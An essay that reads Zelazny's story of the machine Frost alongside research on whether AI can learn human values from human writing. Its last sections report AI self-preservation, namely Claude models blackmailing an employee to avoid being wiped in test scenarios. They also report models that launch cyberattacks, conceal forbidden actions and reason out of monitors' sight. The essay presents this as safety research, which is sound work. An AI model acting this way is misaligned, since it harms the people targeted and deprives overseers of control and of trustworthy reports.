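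A later experiment suggests how this works. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various manufactured things were likely to have. Both groups gave more colours to a fairy tale book than to an instruction manual. One blind participant explained that such books are for children and that "colors grab a kid's attention". On average, a blind person's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, and a sighted person's at 0.72. Seeing evidently helps, but the blind participants could estimate fairly well by considering what the maker wanted. One might begin to understand a painting in the same way.

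Some of the gaps concern facts that aren't arbitrary. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites earlier research in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, blind participants who mostly knew the colours of fruit and vegetables didn't sort them by colour. People may also reach the same answers by different means. Ostarek and Bottini's *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes a brain-imaging experiment in which sighted people drew on the visual cortex to judge how similar colours were, while blind people drew on regions involved in language.

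Even feelings about colour may depend a good deal on language. Jonauskaite and colleagues, in *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, found that colour-blind people link colours to emotions in nearly the same way as everyone else. Most colour-blind people see some colours, so this is weaker evidence than the research on blindness.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that nobody can understand what they haven't experienced. They are weaker evidence that Frost can do so, because a person born blind lacks one sense but can reason from the rest of human life. She knows, for example, what it is to want a child's attention. Frost starts with no human experience, yet he works out from the books why people wanted the Earth rebuilt. He does worse in the art gallery, where he finds only shapes and pigments. He could presumably have said why a sculptor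 would carve a woman in horror, but he had gone there to feel something, and he takes his lack of feeling as a failure to understand.

### What Frost takes back to his circuits

Mordel thinks that only a human body can supply human experience because Man's perceptions were "organic". The story doesn't support this very well. Frost's second set of artificial senses had organic parts and gave him nothing new. Then, after five minutes in a human body, he returned to the same sealed circuits as before and despaired in them.

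If that despair is a real feeling, Frost's circuits can support a feeling. They are then in something like the state that an experience leaves behind, which RoboMary reaches by using her model. A sufficiently clever Frost might have put his circuits into that state directly, without growing hundreds of bodies.

Some philosophers would say that Frost couldn't learn what human experience is like from a description, because he would need to have had the experience himself. Dennett quotes Michael Tye's view that nobody can have the concept of a certain kind of experience without having had such an experience. He counters with the example of Swamp Mary, who has never seen red. A bolt of lightning happens to rearrange her brain into exactly the state that seeing a red rose would have produced, so she reacts to her first rose as if she had seen many before. The example is silly, as Dennett himself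 thinks, but it makes it hard to say what a real experience of red would have added.

Mordel can still defend a weaker claim. Frost felt the fear while he was in the human body, and he may have brought back only a memory of it and the conclusion that his project was hopeless. Solcom, using Mordel's old phrase, asks Frost whether a machine can turn itself inside out and be a Man, and Frost says no. The scene therefore leaves open whether a machine could have a human feeling for the first time without a body, though it does suggest that a machine could keep one afterward.

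### Could he have known that it was worth it?

If Mordel is right about description, Frost also had a practical problem, because he had to decide whether to become something he couldn't yet understand. The philosopher L. A. Paul examines such choices in *Transformative Experience* (2014). We are usually supposed to choose by considering how good and how likely each outcome is. Paul argues that this method fails when an experience teaches us something we could learn in no other way and also changes what we care about. Her main real example is having a first child. She also asks readers to imagine that they could become vampires, and that all their friends have done it and say it's wonderful, but that a human can't understand why.

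Frost is worse off than the would-be vampire. He has an enormous amount of testimony about being human, but all of it comes from people who were always human, because no machine has become Man and reported back.

Frost's five-minute trial lets him try Manhood before evaluating it, but this is rather like judging a life by the first five minutes after birth. He decides firmly against it, and the machines put him back in the human body anyway. Six months later he laughs and makes plans. This doesn't quite prove the machines right, because by then he has a Man's preferences, which he didn't have when he begged them to stop.

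Paul suggests that we can choose such an experience to find out what it is like and who we will become. This fits Frost better than any calculation would, because he has hardly thought about what he will do as a Man.

Critics of Paul have pointed out that people can also have reasons that don't depend on what the experience will be like. A person might have a child to carry on a family, for example. Frost's remark to Solcom about the empty house offers such a reason, and he adds that a machine is no good without someone to serve. He could have weighed this at the Pole without ever feeling cold, but he brings it up only when Solcom tries to stop him, after the transfer has begun.

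## Can an AI learn human values from human records?

Later readers, not Zelazny, compared Frost to modern AI systems. A reader's note from December 2019 calls Frost "an AI" who studies the objects and books people left behind, but it doesn't mention alignment. Unlike the makers of AIs now in use, Frost's makers are dead, so he can't ask them what a book meant and they can't tell him when he gets it wrong. If Frost could work out from the records what people cared about, an AI with living people to correct it ought to manage at least as well.

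### The size of the library

Mordel delivers 100 to 150 volumes a week, which comes to 520,000 to 780,000 in a century. Zelazny doesn't say how long the books are, but if each has 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, Frost reads 52 to 78 billion words.

Frost was right to be surprised that there were so few books, since language models are trained on more text than he read. OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020) on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is perhaps 225 billion English words. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. At the same pace, the Library of Man would take between 4,600 and 7,000 years. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 (2025) gives a training set of 36 trillion tokens, which is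 several hundred times what Frost read.

Qwen3's training data is larger than the Library, but it includes a good deal of computer code and some text written by other models, whereas every book in the Library had a human author. Still, if Frost read too little to learn human values, today's models don't have that problem.

### People doing things and other people getting upset

Even before language models worked well, researchers hoped that machines could learn human values from written records. In a 2017 talk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell remarked that almost everything people write is about somebody doing something and somebody else being upset about it. Russell wants machines to start out uncertain about what people prefer and to treat what people do as evidence. He saw the written record as an enormous source of evidence because it describes both people's actions and others'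 objections to them.

In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison used stories to teach a simulated agent how people normally behave. A robot told to fetch a prescription as fast as possible might rob the pharmacy, if that were the fastest way. Nobody could list everything the robot mustn't do, but in ordinary stories about a trip to the pharmacy, people stand in line and pay. Riedl and Harrison collected simple stories like this, merged them into a map of how such a trip normally goes, and rewarded the agent for following it. They suggested that a machine able to understand stories could learn the values of the culture that told them, which is more or less what Frost hoped for when he asked for the books.

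Their agent needed a separate map for each sort of errand, but language models don't. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) observed that GPT-4 generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what its user meant rather than what the user literally said. Nobody had written those judgements into it one at a time. It had learned most of what it needed by predicting text, and further training had taught it to use that knowledge in answering people.

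### Did they want to die?

There is a limit to what any observer can infer from behaviour, however much they see. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this for inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers what someone wants from what they do.

Human values are hard to infer from behaviour because people make mistakes. What a person does depends on both what they want and how well they pursue it. Their wants can be represented by R, a score for every action in every situation, and their way of turning wants into actions by p, the planner, which includes all their skill and biases. Their behaviour is then p(R). An observer sees only this behaviour and has to recover both R and p from it.

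The proof is very short. For any set of wants, some planner would turn them into the observed behaviour, even if that planner just ignores the wants and does what the person did. So the behaviour can't rule out any wants. More observation won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

The story is vague about how people died out, but an atomic war seems to have played a large part. Suppose Frost concludes that they destroyed themselves. The natural explanation is that they wanted to live and made a terrible mistake, but they could also have wanted to die and done it deliberately. Hospitals are evidence against the second explanation, but they don't rule it out, because people planning to die this way would still need a large and fairly healthy workforce to build enough missiles.

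The records may also fit the hypothesis that humans wanted to die but were very bad at acting on that wish. Every day for thousands of years they worked against it by eating, seeing doctors and looking both ways before crossing the road. On this reading, the war was a lapse in that pattern, and it gave them the death they wanted.

Most people would reject the last two explanations as absurdly contrived, but preferring the simplest theory that fits would not help Frost choose between the natural theory and the theory that people were hopeless at dying. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. The theory that people were hopeless at dying reverses both the wants in the natural theory and the planner's response to them. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is hardly any longer.

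Some useless explanations are probably simpler than the sensible one. For example, people may have always wanted to do exactly what they did and never made a mistake. A sensible theory has to describe human error, which is full of odd detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to include the causes and sizes of such effects. This part of the argument is plausible but unproven.

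Frost's explanation of the rebuilding order holds only if people wanted to live. A machine that had the same books but believed people did not want to live would conclude that the rebuilding was a mistake, and might well leave the Earth empty as a kindness.

### What they said they wanted

Frost can consult the Library, so he doesn't have to guess what people valued from their missiles and hospitals. People wrote that they wanted to live, dreaded the war and were sorry about the previous one. Regret is especially useful because it marks an action as a mistake, which behaviour alone doesn't reveal.

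But writing is something people do, so it is more behaviour. A species that wanted to die and always did the opposite of what it wanted would presumably also write that it wanted to live. To use the books as Frost does, he has to assume that people mostly mean what they write, and that they have some idea what they want. He also has to assume that "I wish I hadn't" reports an error and isn't just good manners. (He classifies "sorry" as a figure of speech, which is a bad start.)

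Even sincere people are unreliable when they describe their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people's reports of their own values shifted with the order of the questions. Some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. So an observer who trusts people's own accounts still has to decide which account to use, since the same person may give different ones at different times.

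This is less damaging to the hopeful case than it sounds, because people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. They call these assumptions normative, meaning that they concern what counts as reasonable and not just what happens, and hope that a machine with a few of them could learn the rest from enough data.

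The books are full of people applying these assumptions. A novel hardly works unless the reader can tell that a character wants one thing and is foolishly doing another. A language model that predicts novels well has therefore learned how people distinguish wants from errors. The proof still applies, since nothing in the novels shows that this way of reading people is correct. The records therefore need a supplement, but only a small one. Someone has to tell the model to read people as people read each other, which is far simpler than writing the impossible list of rules that Riedl and Harrison wanted to avoid.

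### Flowers and justice

Mordel would say that the model still has only words for things it has never felt. If descriptions don't supply experience, the model's knowledge of human concerns could have gaps. Researchers can look for these gaps by asking models and people the same questions.

Xu and colleagues did this with about 4,400 words that large groups of people had already rated for two published collections. Some ratings had no direct connection with the senses, such as how good or bad, exciting, or easy to imagine the thing is. Others measured how far people experience the thing through each of six senses, or through actions with five parts of the body. Xu and colleagues gave four models the same instructions as the human raters, then checked whether a model agreed with an individual person about as well as one person agrees with another. The table gives the number of comparisons in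 which they found no sign that the model did worse.

| What the ratings concern | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini together |
|---|---|---|
| Neither senses nor movement (7 features) | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Senses (6 features) | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Movement (5 features) | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

So the models captured fairly well whether people like flowers, but much less of what people do with them. For learning values, the likes matter more. GPT-3.5, which was trained only on text, ranked words from bad to good very much as people do, with a correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement).

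Pictures seem to help with the rest. GPT-4 had trained on images as well as text, and its advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest on the features most closely connected with sight. The strength of a feature's connection with sight accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved, but only 26 per cent between Google's PaLM and Gemini. Both newer models also differed from the older ones in many other ways, so images may not explain all of the improvement. Frost went further, equipping himself with eyes, ears and a nose, and thought they did nothing for him, although he never took a comparable rating test.

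In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on abstract words such as "justice". In their main experiment, they asked the models for four things that came to mind for each of 293 words, and sorted the answers into four kinds: sensations and actions, emotions and inner states, social matters, and mere verbal associations. They then compared the mix for each word with the mix in people's answers.

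The models gave too many verbal associations and too few emotions. The best model's answers had an average correlation of 0.37 with people's answers, while the answers of two groups of people would have a correlation of about 0.97. Some of the gap may be because the human answers came from German speakers and the models worked in English, but a second experiment with other words and categories gave similar results. Larger models did no better. The models' answers were also much more similar to one another than to people's answers.

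Then Chlapanis and colleagues asked the models directly how strongly each of 751 nouns relates to emotion, morality, colour and eleven other things. The best correlation rose to 0.76, against 0.89 for people, and this time larger models did better. So the models contain a lot of information about how feelings attach to ideas, but it doesn't show in their answers unless someone asks for it.

This may hardly matter for an AI that only answers questions. It might matter more for an AI that works alone for a day, since nobody is there to ask how people will feel about what it is doing. That is a guess, because what a model lists for "justice" in an experiment may poorly predict what it takes into account at work.

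### The genie that knows

Even if the remaining gaps close and an AI comes to know what people value as well as anyone does, it still might not care about those values. A well-known dispute about this began with Barnett's 2023 essay, addressed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had long argued that alignment is very hard.

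Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected a powerful AI to be ignorant of human values. His argument was about a different task, which MIRI called value identification. This meant producing something explicit that could tell good outcomes from bad ones, so that engineers could direct a machine towards the good ones. MIRI had said this would be difficult because human values are so complicated. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" as a depiction of AI. By 2023, one could ask GPT-4 whether flooding the room was a good idea. Barnett concluded that MIRI should now consider alignment somewhat easier than it had before.

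Soares's answer, which Barnett quotes in a footnote, was that of course an AI could read Wikipedia, watch some humans and work out what they value, but "the hard bit is in making it care". An earlier MIRI research agenda had used evolution to make the same point, that understanding what you were made for needn't make you want to pursue it. People know that natural selection produced sexual pleasure because it leads to children, and they use contraceptives anyway.

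Yudkowsky and Soares developed this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training rewards behaviour, and that many different inner drives can produce the same good behaviour during training. Evolution gave people a taste for sweet things because sugar supplied energy, but people later invented sweeteners that supply none. Similarly, an AI that behaved well in training might turn out to want something related to human welfare but not the same, and with enough power it would pursue that instead.

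Barnett seems right about what GPT-4 showed. He never said that it cared, and much of the quarrel was over what MIRI people had believed ten years earlier, which he thought less important than what they believe now. But his proposal also depends on honesty. He notes that an AI which merely understood human values might lie about them or keep quiet. Engineers who rely on a model to tell them which outcomes are good need it to answer honestly, and honesty is part of the conduct that Soares thinks is hard to obtain. Another problem arises if a very powerful system then searches for the outcome the model rates highest. That outcome may be a bizarre one that the model has misjudged, because the search can pick out errors in the ratings as well as very good outcomes.

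Evan Hubinger, who works closely with language models, considers most current ones "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He says the choice between what Claude 3 Opus and a typical human would each want after long reflection would be close, and that he would probably pick Claude, but he remains very worried about future models.

### Stories about good machines

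Recent experiments at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, suggest that texts can make a language model behave better or worse, as well as teach it how people behave.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why earlier Claude models sometimes behaved badly in invented dilemmas. In one, the model reads a company's email and learns that an employee is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. In this scenario, the model often blackmailed him. Kutasov and colleagues favour the explanation that nobody had trained the model for such situations, so it fell back on what it had read about how AIs act in dramatic stories, much of it probably science fiction. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits the idea that it was playing a stock character.

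Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which it had behaved properly, but its rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also had the model reason about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. With nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations worked equally well. In these, the model faced no dilemma itself but gave thoughtful advice to people who did.

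Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why) and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations, and some narrated what the character was thinking and how it stayed calm. In related experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later training.

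This is quite close to what Riedl and Harrison had hoped for ten years earlier. The one large difference is that language models, rather than people, wrote these stories to order. The existing human record had apparently been part of the problem. The Library of Man presumably contains as many villains as heroes, and a reader who learns by imitation can imitate either. If Zelazny's story is in the training text, it must be a mixed influence, since Frost ends a war and is kind to Beta but also blows up bridges to pass the time.

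It is harder to say whether the trained model cares about people or has only learned to act as if it did. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, so they weren't merely reciting it. But a model gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what it thinks itself. The tests cover a limited set of situations and, as Kutasov and colleagues say, can't rule out harmful behaviour in others.

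Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside the company's models, was still investigating serious misbehaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. Lindsey wants his team's research to help find the causes of such behaviour and anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. He also reports that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour. His team is trying to read the models' internal activity instead. In the story, Mordel can monitor Frost much more easily, because he can inspect him every half-century and see what he has concluded.
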